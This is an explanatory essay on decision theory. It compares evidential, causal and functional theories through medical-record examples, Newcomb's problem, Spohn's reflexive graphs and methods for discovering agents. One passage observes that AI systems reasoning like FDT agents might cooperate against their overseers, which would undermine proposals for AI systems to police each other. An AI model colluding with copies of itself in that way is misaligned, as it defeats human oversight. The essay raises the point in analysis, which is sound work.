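The drugs help both groups. But 80% of treated patients are very sick, so their overall death rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%. Only 20% of untreated patients are very sick, so their rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. An intervention breaks the link between sickness and treatment, so half the patients are very sick whether or not they are treated, and the death rate is 27.5% with treatment and 35% without it.

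The doctor can't tell how sick a new patient is. If she takes the frequencies in the records as her P and follows EDT, she compares a 41% death rate with the drugs to 20% without, and withholds them. If she instead follows CDT, with the same P and a graph in which sickness affects both treatment and death, she compares 27.5% with the drugs to 35% without, and gives them.

A doctor who could examine the patient wouldn't have this problem. For a very sick patient she would compare 50% with 60%, and for anyone else 5% with 10%, so she would treat under either theory. Conditioning goes wrong in this example only because earlier doctors acted on something that the current doctor can't see.

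The critics' deeper complaint is that EDT's input language is not expressive enough. In a different hospital, doctors treat a random half of patients, and nurses record who is very sick a month later. The drugs raise the proportion who are very sick from 20% to 80%. Every combination of sickness, treatment and death can have the same probability as before. But here the drugs cause the rise in the death rate from 20% to 41%, so the doctor should withhold them.

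If P is just the table of frequencies, EDT receives the same input from both hospitals and must return the same action. CDT receives a different G from each, so it can return different actions. Collecting more records wouldn't distinguish the hospitals, just as it wouldn't distinguish the barometer's two graphs.

### The evidentialist reply

Defenders of EDT reply that this is the wrong P, because the distribution in the equation is supposed to describe the agent's own situation, whereas the records describe what other doctors did after seeing their patients. These defenders point out that no sensible evidentialist would count records that turned out to be about another species either.

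If a doctor can't see how sick a patient is, she can't favour sicker patients for treatment, so her decision to treat is no evidence that the patient is very sick. Her probability that the patient is very sick should be 0.5 whatever she does. Conditioning on her action then gives 27.5% and 35%, so EDT treats the patient. In the other hospital, treatment is evidence that the patient is very sick, so the doctor's probability should be 0.8 if she treats and 0.2 if she doesn't, and EDT withholds the drugs. EDT gets both cases right because P now differs between the two hospitals.

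Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, accept a similar point about its most famous counterexample. In the smoking lesion problem, which has the same structure as Cheryl's breakfast, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. EDT apparently recommends not smoking, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. But in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. They write that the EDT agent's distribution "lies to her" and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

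An older form of the reply, the tickle defence, comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells. If a lesion affects someone's choice, it must do so through her beliefs and desires, and she can notice those before choosing. Once she has taken them into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis and John Pollock each objected that a decision theory should also work for people who don't know their own beliefs and desires.

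### Where the causal knowledge went

Critics reply that the doctor has used a causal model without admitting it. To get from the records to 27.5%, she kept the death rates within each group but discarded the association between sickness and treatment. In the other hospital she kept both. Only her causal knowledge told her which parts of the table would apply to her own patient. If EDT may use that knowledge whenever it needs to, the critics say, it is the same theory as CDT.

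Defenders have a fair answer to the charge of renaming. The doctor used causal knowledge to construct P, but she still evaluated her actions by conditioning, which would give a different answer from CDT in Newcomb's problem. They add that P could include causal knowledge without anyone drawing a graph. A learner that starts with a broad enough range of hypotheses could discover that experimental results tend to carry over to similar patients, and store this as ordinary conditional probabilities. Critics respond that the broadest learners of this kind are uncomputable, so a working doctor could not use them.

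A harder version of the example tests this answer. Doctors give a first dose of HAART at random, measure each patient's vital signs, and use them to decide on a second dose. The patient's underlying health, which nobody observes, affects both the vital signs and the chance of death.

Comparing death rates directly is misleading here because sicker patients get the second dose more often. The usual correction compares patients with the same vital signs and then averages over how common those signs are among all patients. That is also wrong, because the first dose changes the vital signs, and the average hides part of its effect. The correct calculation weights the vital signs by how common they are after the first dose in question:

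P(death | do(first, second)) = Σ P(death | first, signs, second) × P(signs | first)

An evidentialist can reach the right decisions by considering the two doses separately. At the second dose, the doctor has seen the same vital signs that guided the doctors in the records, so conditioning on those signs and on her action gives the same answer as intervening. At the first dose, randomisation has already removed any link to the patient's health. She must also allow for what she will do later, but she never needs the do operator.

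She does need to know what caused the treatments, namely that the first dose was random and that doctors chose the second using only the first dose and the vital signs. If the doctors had also relied on how ill a patient looked, she would draw the wrong conclusions from the same table of numbers.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what a decision theory takes as input. If the input is a problem description, such as a set of hospital records, then EDT with a simple rule for turning frequencies into P leads to dangerous choices. If the input is a finished model, the HAART example doesn't refute EDT, because an accurate P for the doctor's own situation leads to the right choice. The critics have shown that someone needs causal knowledge to build that P, but not that the decision theory itself needs G as an input.

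This distinction matters to anyone building a system. Suppose a program learns P by counting records and passes it to a separate routine that chooses. Replacing CDT with EDT in that routine would change which patients get the drugs. If the learning program already corrected for how earlier doctors chose, the replacement would make no difference.

### An accurate model that still gives bad advice

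Even an accurate P may not be enough, because EDT's P includes the agent's probabilities for her own actions. Conditioning on an action means dividing by its probability, so if that probability is zero, the calculation is undefined and the action is left out of EDT's comparison. An agent who is certain that she will take a $1 bill can't use EDT to compare that with taking a $100 bill.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that a little uncertainty doesn't fix this. In their cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of hitting her brain and making her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up.

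Suppose that, according to her model, she takes the $1 unless a ray hits her. Taking the $100 would then mean that a ray had hit her, so its expected value is $100 − $1,000, or −$900. She therefore takes the $1, as her model predicted. If, according to her model, she took the $100 unless a ray hit her, taking the $100 would be worth $100 and taking the $1 would be worth −$999, so she would take the $100. Each model is accurate for the agent who has it, but she gets $99 less with the first.

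An agent using CDT takes the $100 in both cases. Her choice doesn't affect cosmic rays, so the tiny expected cost of a check-up is the same whichever bill she takes.

The equation for EDT doesn't rule out an agent who starts with the belief that she takes the $1, though a defender could say that a reasonable agent would never start there. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the equation also leaves open how the agent arrives at a consistent P. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and argued that people can't assign probabilities to their own actions while deliberating about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joyce's reply that a deliberating agent may assign such probabilities, but that CDT, unlike EDT, doesn't need them.

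## Which node counts as the decision

EDT and CDT both evaluate the agent's physical action, ACT. In the palm-reading example, marking Fortune as the decision instead of Surgery? was plainly a mistake. Newcomb's problem is harder because people can agree about its arrows and probabilities and still disagree about which node the agent chooses, and the best choice depends on which node they mark.

### Newcomb's problem

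An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and left. If he predicted one-boxing, he put the million in box B; otherwise he left it empty. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb.

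| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The action can't cause the prediction, which came first, and the prediction doesn't cause the action, since the agent never learns it. To explain why they match, a causal graph needs a common cause, such as the agent's disposition to take one box or two. Arrows run from the disposition to the action and to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of box B, and from the contents and the action to the payoff.

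A CDT agent marks the action. Intervening on it cuts the arrow from the disposition, so the probability p that box B is full is the same whatever she does:

EU(one box) = p × $1,000,000

EU(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p. The predictor's 99% record doesn't appear in the calculation.

Now keep the same graph, but mark the disposition as the decision. Setting it to "one-boxer" fixes the action and also makes the box 99% likely to be full:

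EU(one-boxer) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(two-boxer) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, builds policy-based causal decision theory on this move. Its graph for Newcomb's problem is the same as CDT's, and only the point of intervention differs. With these payoffs, one-boxing then has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

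EDT reaches the same two figures without changing which node counts as the decision. Taking one box is evidence of a one-boxing disposition, and therefore of a full box, and EDT includes that evidence in its calculation. Its figure for one-boxing is $990,000, which is 99% of $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000.

### The output of a decision function

In functional decision theory (FDT), the node marked as the decision is the output of the mathematical function that the agent computes when she decides, not an action or a psychological disposition.

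Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such link, because the second would still be pink if the first had been green.

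Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. But subjunctive dependence doesn't need a causal connection, or even a shared history. If humans and aliens had worked out arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree.

Newcomb's predictor has a model of the agent, which works like a second calculator. An error in the model weakens the link between the prediction and the agent's decision but doesn't remove it, just as a faulty calculator would still usually give the right answer. An FDT agent therefore imagines the prediction changing along with her decision, and takes one box.

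An FDT agent doesn't do this with every correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, a CDT agent can reuse her graph from Newcomb's problem by renaming the nodes, with the lesion in place of the disposition and cancer in place of the prediction. An FDT agent can't reuse hers, because a lesion doesn't model anybody's reasoning. Her new graph has an arrow from the decision function to smoking but none to cancer, so she smokes. EDT, at least in its simple form, one-boxes but doesn't smoke, and CDT does the opposite.

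Yudkowsky had earlier argued that the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. A CDT agent would accept an offer to bind her to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse an offer to bind her to not smoking, because it would not affect whether she has the lesion.

### A model that names its own function

The equation for FDT looks much like the one for CDT:

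FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in 𝒜 of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

As before, P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, and x is her observations. The expression in quotation marks is the name of a variable in her model that represents the output of the calculation she is carrying out. The expression on the left, without quotation marks, is the actual output.

This seems circular in two ways. The first is that she appears to need the answer before she can calculate it. But a model can contain a variable whose value nobody has worked out yet, and she only has to set that variable to each possible action in turn, as with the Surgery? node.

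The other worry is an infinite regress. The variable's name refers to P, and P contains the variable, so writing out the name in full would seem to require a copy of P inside P, another copy inside that one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by citing the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any computable procedure that takes a program's code as an input, the theorem guarantees that some program carries out that procedure on its own code.

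The usual construction, known as quining, works even in English. Consider this instruction:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can lead anyone who follows it to write out the whole instruction, even though it doesn't contain a complete copy of itself. It can contain half of itself in quotation marks and a method for rebuilding the rest. An agent's model can refer to itself in the same way, so the self-reference is harmless.

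However, Kleene's theorem doesn't determine which arrows leave the new node. Given fixed inputs, a function has only one possible output, so imagining a different one is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with a "true" operator, which would update the distribution P to a scenario where some logical sentence holds, but they say it isn't clear how to define one. They instead require the graph G to include logical dependencies as well as causal ones, so that they can reuse the do operator. Nobody has a general method for learning those logical dependencies.

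Yudkowsky and Soares also consider having the agent imagine that she used a different function, which is at least logically possible but doesn't help. The predictor modelled her actual function, so she would still have to work out what the predictor would have done if that function had behaved like the other one. They describe the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

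### When the agent can see inside the box

In a variant by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if it predicts that the agent will take only box B on seeing it full. If she sees it full, EDT and CDT both condition on that observation and recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. The predictor can anticipate this, so agents who follow either theory almost always find box B empty.

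An FDT agent doesn't condition on the full box. Her model has separate variables for her function's output on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one, and her observation determines which of them she sets. Suppose she would take both boxes if box B were empty. Setting the "full" variable to one-boxing then gives:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Setting the node to two-boxing gives an expected $11,000, as in the original problem, because in that hypothetical the box in front of her is probably empty. So she leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million dollars and could take both.

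Yudkowsky and Soares defend this result by comparing it to a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift into town in exchange for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in town, the passenger gains nothing by paying, yet someone who wasn't going to pay would probably still be in the desert. If survival is worth $1,000,000, the problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes. Even so, many people would pay the driver but take both boxes.

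Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference comes from the framing, perhaps because dying in a desert is more vivid or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. But if the moral reason is good, people can consistently pay the driver and take both boxes, since nobody has promised the predictor anything.

### Separating the decision from the decision rule

FDT differs from CDT in several ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference produces which verdict. MacDermott and colleagues separate these differences with mechanised causal graphs, which other researchers also use to test whether a system is an agent.

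A mechanised graph gives each ordinary variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the decision rule to the decision, and another runs to the mechanism of the prediction because the predictor responds to how the agent decides. The decision rule replaces the vaguer "disposition". Unlike a causal influence diagram, this graph includes probabilities for the decision.

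MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two axes. A theory can be evidential, causal or functional, depending on whether it conditions, intervenes in a physical causal graph, or intervenes in a graph that includes logical dependence. It can also be "updateful", meaning that it evaluates the decision and conditions on observations, or "updateless", meaning that it evaluates the decision rule and doesn't condition on them. This gives six theories:

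| Theory | How it evaluates an option | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the decision and observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the decision, conditions on observations | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Same as CDT, but in a logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the decision rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
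| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the decision rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervenes on the decision rule in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

One sentence in the paper has CDT one-boxing in the transparent version, but this contradicts both the paper's own table and CDT's formula.

In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant, and the physical and logical graphs are the same. CDT and updateless CDT therefore differ here only in which node they mark as the decision, and this difference alone leads them to recommend different actions.

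With transparent boxes, an agent who treats her decision rule as the decision node still takes both boxes if she conditions on seeing a full box. She already knows what the prediction was, so no rule can change it in her hypotheticals. To one-box, she must also stop conditioning on what she sees.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma separates updateless CDT from FDT. Two agents with identical source code each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that this is Newcomb's problem with a twin in place of the predictor.

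Updateless CDT and FDT both mark the agent's decision rule as the decision, but MacDermott and colleagues note that "intervening on the rule" could mean either changing the physical result of compiling the code in this one machine, which leaves the twin as it was, or changing how the code compiles everywhere, which changes the twin too. Updateless CDT uses the first, physical meaning and defects, while FDT uses the second, logical meaning and cooperates.

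This is more plausible for software than it sounds, because developers can copy programs exactly. MacDermott and colleagues mention proposals to keep AI systems honest by having them police each other. These proposals assume the systems will act against each other, as CDT agents do in this dilemma. Systems that reason like FDT agents might instead cooperate against their overseers.

Updateless EDT gives the same verdicts as FDT in the table and needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute, since the two seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

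A blackmail problem from Soares and Benja Fallenstein shows that ordinary EDT is not a substitute. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. She receives the letter.

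Given the letter, paying is proof that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. An agent whose rule is to pay loses $1,000,000 in 10% of cases and $1,000 in the other 90%, an average of $100,900. An agent whose rule is to refuse loses an average of $100,000. Updateless EDT compares these two averages and refuses. CDT and FDT also refuse, because nothing the agent does affects whether the house has termites.

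### Why predictions must depend on the rule

In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor fills box B if the agent will in fact take one box. This condition can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the agent's rule is to take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. If the predictor expects one-boxing and fills box B, she takes both. If it expects two-boxing and leaves box B empty, she takes only box B. Every prediction is wrong, so no predictor could be 99% accurate about her.

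In this version, an arrow runs from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result before she chooses. If the prediction also depends on the decision, another arrow runs back and the graph has a cycle. The problem remains even if the arrows aren't read causally, because even the claim that predictions match decisions 99% of the time is false of this agent.

Forbidding rules like hers would avoid the problem, but MacDermott and colleagues instead treat an accurate prediction as depending on the decision rule. Arrows run from the rule to the prediction and the decision, and from the prediction to the decision, so there is no cycle. Any probabilities for predictions given rules are then compatible with any probabilities for decisions given predictions.

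Drescher's version fits this pattern, because what an agent would do on seeing a full box is a fact about her rule, even if she never sees one. His predictor has no difficulty with the contrary agent. She would take both boxes if box B were full, so the predictor leaves it empty 99% of the time, and she then takes the empty box. Each of the four possible rules has a definite value:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
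|---|---|---|
| One box | Two boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $11,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $10,010 |

### A causal decision theorist who takes one box

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues for one-boxing using only ordinary causes. Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976. His argument depends on separating an action from the decision that causes it, and he starts with a case where the two happen at different times.

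In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist will scan your brain at midnight and pay you $10,000 if you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you don't have to drink it to be paid. When noon comes, you will therefore have no reason to drink. But if you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

Spohn adds a node for the decision, by which he means the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention. He takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider. If you decide only at noon, the decision has an arrow to drinking but none to the scanner, and you should decide not to drink. If you decide before midnight, the decision has arrows to both. Deciding to drink then gets you $10,000 for a few bad hours, which is worth it.

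He gives Newcomb's problem the same structure, with the agent's decision as a common cause of the prediction and the action. Deciding to take one box causes the predictor to fill it, so a causal decision theorist should decide to take one box. Eells had proposed a graph in which the common cause is an unknown earlier factor. His tickle defence applies to that graph, so an agent who knows her own state of mind should take both boxes.

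Spohn calls a graph with separate decision nodes a reflexive decision graph. It differs from an influence diagram in several respects:

- An influence diagram uses one node for both deciding and acting, while a reflexive graph has a decision node and an action node, and the action's only parent is the decision.
- The arrows into a reflexive graph's decision node are not information links. They show whatever causes the agent's state of mind, which can include observations.
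- A reflexive model comes with probabilities for its decisions, as a mechanised graph does, and the agent is certain which decision situation she is in now.

A decision node in a reflexive graph can also affect things other than the action. Spohn says his whole argument depends on this. He finds it common in everyday life, where people's faces and gestures often reveal their intentions.

He also shows how to turn a reflexive graph back into an ordinary one. He deletes the decision node, which was the common cause of the action and the prediction, and replaces the lost connection with an arrow from the action to the prediction. The prediction came first, but he doesn't believe in backward causation; the arrow only stands in for the deleted common cause. An arrow in the other direction would be useless, because the next step is to cut every arrow into the action.

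We could draw Spohn's version as a causal influence diagram by marking the early decision as the decision node, with arrows to the prediction and the action. With a 99% predictor, the best policy would be one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing. If we marked the later physical action as the decision node instead, the best policy would be two-boxing. Causal influence diagrams effectively assume CDT, but the answer they give to Newcomb's problem still depends on which node is marked as the decision.

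Spohn considers the objection that in Newcomb's problem, unlike the toxin puzzle, the agent decides only when she is standing in front of the boxes. He replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. In the same way, most people believed there are no polar bears in Africa before they thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

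It does seem weak. If she only discovers a commitment she already had, it is unclear in what sense she is choosing it now. If she decides when she faces the boxes, her decision comes after the prediction and can't be an ordinary cause of it. FDT avoids this dilemma because a mathematical function isn't located in time, but FDT has to rely on logical dependence to do this.

Barnett suspects that policy-based CDT is equivalent to Spohn's theory but finds Spohn's version opaque. Each value of Spohn's decision node is an entire decision situation, with its own graph and probabilities. The values of Barnett's policy node are simple statements of the form "be the kind of agent who takes action a in this problem".

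### What the agent controls

A causalist can object that all these theories mark something the agent doesn't control as the decision. When she reaches the boxes, the predictor has already examined her disposition, her decision rule or a model of her decision function, and she can now determine only which boxes she picks up. Marking an earlier node would then be like marking the prize in the example of the student who can only choose whether to study.

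The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causalist position that explains why the other marks are tempting. On this view, someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should try to become disposed to one-box, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. But an action can be irrational even if it was rational to acquire the disposition that led to it. Two-boxing is still the rational act for someone already at the boxes, given her circumstances. Causalists add that the problem is unusual in rewarding irrationality.

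Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what an agent will decide, not to how she decides it. They agree that some problems are unfair, such as one in which a mind-reader rewards anyone who chooses an option because it comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever decision theory they use. Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of a fair problem, and they acknowledge that one obstacle is a game that punishes everyone who acts like a copy of a certain FDT agent. The game's payoffs depend only on actions, yet that agent always loses.

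They also deny that CDT does better on control. A deterministic agent can physically take only one action, just as a function can have only one output. If she can imagine taking a different action, they argue, she can equally imagine her function having a different output. This shows that both theories use impossible hypotheticals, but not that both choices of decision node are equally good, because a causalist wants hypotheticals that hold the past fixed, and only CDT's do that.

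Neither side can settle which node is the decision by comparing winnings. FDT agents usually leave with $1 million and CDT agents usually don't, but this compares agents with different dispositions, as we do when we mark the disposition as the decision. Causalists hold the contents of box B fixed and compare the two actions, as we do when we mark the action as the decision, and two-boxing then always wins by $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares make part of this point when they say that every expected utility theory has its own notion of a dominant action.

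Both comparisons could come from real experiments. MacDermott and colleagues describe how to estimate CDT's probabilities by assigning actions at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. Such a trial would find that two-boxing adds $1,000. For updateless CDT, one would assign decision rules at random instead, and if the predictor could examine the subjects afterwards, one-boxers would do better by $979,000. Both results would be correct, so the disagreement is about which experiment resembles the situation of someone deciding now.

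Another problem is harder for CDT. Death perfectly predicts where an agent will be tomorrow and will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. If she expects to stay, CDT tells her to flee, because intervening on her action leaves Death in Damascus. If she expects to flee, it tells her to stay. Someone then offers her, for $1, a random coin that Death can't predict. She values survival at $1,000,000, and using the coin would give her a 50% chance of it. But her hypotheticals treat Death's location as independent of her choice, so she calculates that she has at least a 50% chance without the coin. She therefore refuses it, even though she believes she will certainly die without it.

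This is a serious problem for marking the action when a predictor is involved, but it doesn't show that the agent controls her decision function. FDT also has an uncomfortable case. A blackmailer will release a secret that costs the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000, and sends the threat only after predicting that she will pay. Suppose that 0.09% of the time the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. A rule of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a rule of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses and loses $1,000,000 rather than pay $1,000, even though she has received the threat and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result because it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who refuses.

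Marking a policy as the decision can also include too much. Barnett describes a gym where someone who preregistered gains $50 by signing up, while someone who didn't loses $50. An agent can't remember whether she preregistered and gives it a probability of 20%. Signing up is worth 0.2 × $50 − 0.8 × $50 = −$30, so she shouldn't. But if her policy node covered both steps, the best policy would be to preregister and sign up, and she would sign up now because that is the policy's second step. Barnett avoids this by letting the policy node specify only the action she is currently considering. He argues that this restriction isn't arbitrary, because if she is uncertain about what she did earlier, her present choice of policy doesn't determine it.

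The two sides disagree much less about someone who chooses a decision rule before any prediction takes place. A programmer who sets an agent's rule before the predictor inspects its code causally affects whether the predictor fills the box. CDT and FDT both recommend that the programmer install one-boxing. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for predictions not yet made but keep using it for those already made.

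## Finding the decision node and the action set in a real system

In every example so far, someone had already drawn the graph, marked the decision node and listed the actions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls CDT underspecified because the theory doesn't explain how to do this for a real machine.

### A machine without an action node

CDT needs a graph in which the agent's action is a single node. An accurate physical model of a computer would contain transistors and voltages, and none of these is "the action". A modeller can draw a boundary around some of the transistors and treat their joint output as the action, but CDT doesn't specify where to draw it.

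Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to produce an oscillating circuit using a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by varying and selecting them. In a simulation, the algorithm would have produced one. On real hardware, it instead turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A diagram of only the circuit's components would have left out the source of the oscillation.

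An agent may also run on several machines at once, which makes it unclear whether their outputs are one action or many. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so which other actions it "could have taken" depends on what "could" means. Soares and Fallenstein raise this last problem but take the action set as given.

Their other case is an agent that can overheat and whose actions need different amounts of computation. They think a graph could probably represent this, but that it isn't obvious how to do so when the model has reduced all the transistors to one node.

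Suppose a delivery robot has a standard route worth 8 and can work out a better one worth 10. Working it out makes the robot overheat 30% of the time, which reduces the value by 10. Ignoring the overheating would wrongly favor working out the better route. The expected value of doing so is only 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7, so the robot should stick to the standard route.

The computing happens before the action, so it is a common cause of the action and the heat. Intervening on the action cuts its link to the computing, which makes the risk of overheating the same for both routes. CDT therefore rates the better route higher by 2. This is good advice once the robot has done the computing, but by then the choice of route can't keep it cool. If the modeller instead marks "whether to start the calculation" as the decision, CDT recommends the standard route. CDT's recommendation depends on which node is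 marked as the decision, as it does in Newcomb's problem.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose finding the decision node by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that blocks a pipe does not, because its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

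The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

P(cheese, if the mouse chooses right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese, if the mouse chooses left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

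So the mouse should go right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change goes left. The results also swap if the ice gets so bad that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. With both changes, going right is best again. If p is the probability of ending up on the chosen side and q is the probability that the cheese is on the right, choosing right beats choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

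This suggests an answer to the puzzle about determinism, although Kenton and colleagues don't present it as one. A mouse that always goes right could have gone left, in the sense that it would have gone left if the cheese had usually been there.

### Changes that the mouse can learn about

The mouse can adapt only to changes it can find out about. Kenton and colleagues represent this with a mechanised causal graph, in which the mouse's decision rule is the mechanism for its choice, p describes the mechanism for its position, and q describes the mechanism for whether it gets the cheese from a given position.

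Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse on the ice every day, and the mouse learns only from previous days. A mechanism intervention changes where the cheese usually is, and the change applies every day, so the mouse can learn it. The experimenter waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle and then records its decision rule. An object-level intervention moves the cheese on a single day after the mouse has settled. The mouse goes right as usual, but this isn't evidence against its being an agent, because it couldn't have known that the cheese had moved.

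Even a change in the decision rule doesn't reveal what the mouse wants, since the rule responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore apply two tests to each arrow between mechanisms:

- The agent's rule must still respond to a variable's mechanism when the experimenter stops that variable from affecting anything else. If the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, its rule would no longer respond to the ice. Position is therefore only a means to an end. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the rule still responds.
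- The response must disappear when the experimenter stops the decision from affecting anything. If going left or right made no difference to where the mouse ended up, it would have no reason to change its rule.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both tests terminal. The only terminal arrow in the mouse's graph runs from the mechanism for getting the cheese to the decision rule, so the mouse's choice is the decision node and getting the cheese is the utility node.

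### From experiments to an influence diagram and back

Kenton and colleagues turn this into three algorithms. Their influence diagrams can contain several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities.

| Algorithm | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised Causal Graph Discovery | Results of interventions on variables and mechanisms | A mechanised graph with its terminal arrows labelled |
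| Agency Identification | A labelled mechanised graph | An influence diagram |
| Mechanism Identification | An influence diagram | A labelled mechanised graph |

The discovery algorithm takes two variables at a time. It holds all the others fixed, varies the first, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second changes. It then uses the two tests to label the terminal arrows. This works only if the experimenter can measure and set every variable and every mechanism, and can make any variable independent of its parents.

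The Agency Identification algorithm marks a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. If no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

Mechanism Identification works in the opposite direction. It gives every variable a mechanism, uses d-connection to find which mechanisms matter for choosing the best decision rule, and draws arrows from those mechanisms to the rule. An arrow from a utility's mechanism is terminal if the decision can affect that utility by a path that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities.

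Kenton and colleagues prove that these procedures recover the correct influence diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
2. Every agent responds optimally to every mechanism intervention.
3. An agent that finds two rules equally good always breaks the tie in the same way.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows running into them.
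5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

Much weaker conditions are enough to detect a decision. The model has to include something the agent cares about, and the experimenter has to change it in a way that the agent notices and has reason to respond to. Under these conditions, though, the method may also mark variables that aren't decisions. The fourth assumption prevents these false positives, but it comes close to assuming which variables are decisions, since the algorithm identifies decisions by their incoming terminal arrows.

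The algorithms can expose mistakes in a designer's diagram. If the post-choosing system uses a click model based on people who had already read its posts, its policy still depends on how posts affect opinions. This dependence runs between mechanisms, so an ordinary influence diagram doesn't show it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust incentives read off an influence diagram only if no mechanisms except decision rules have incoming arrows.

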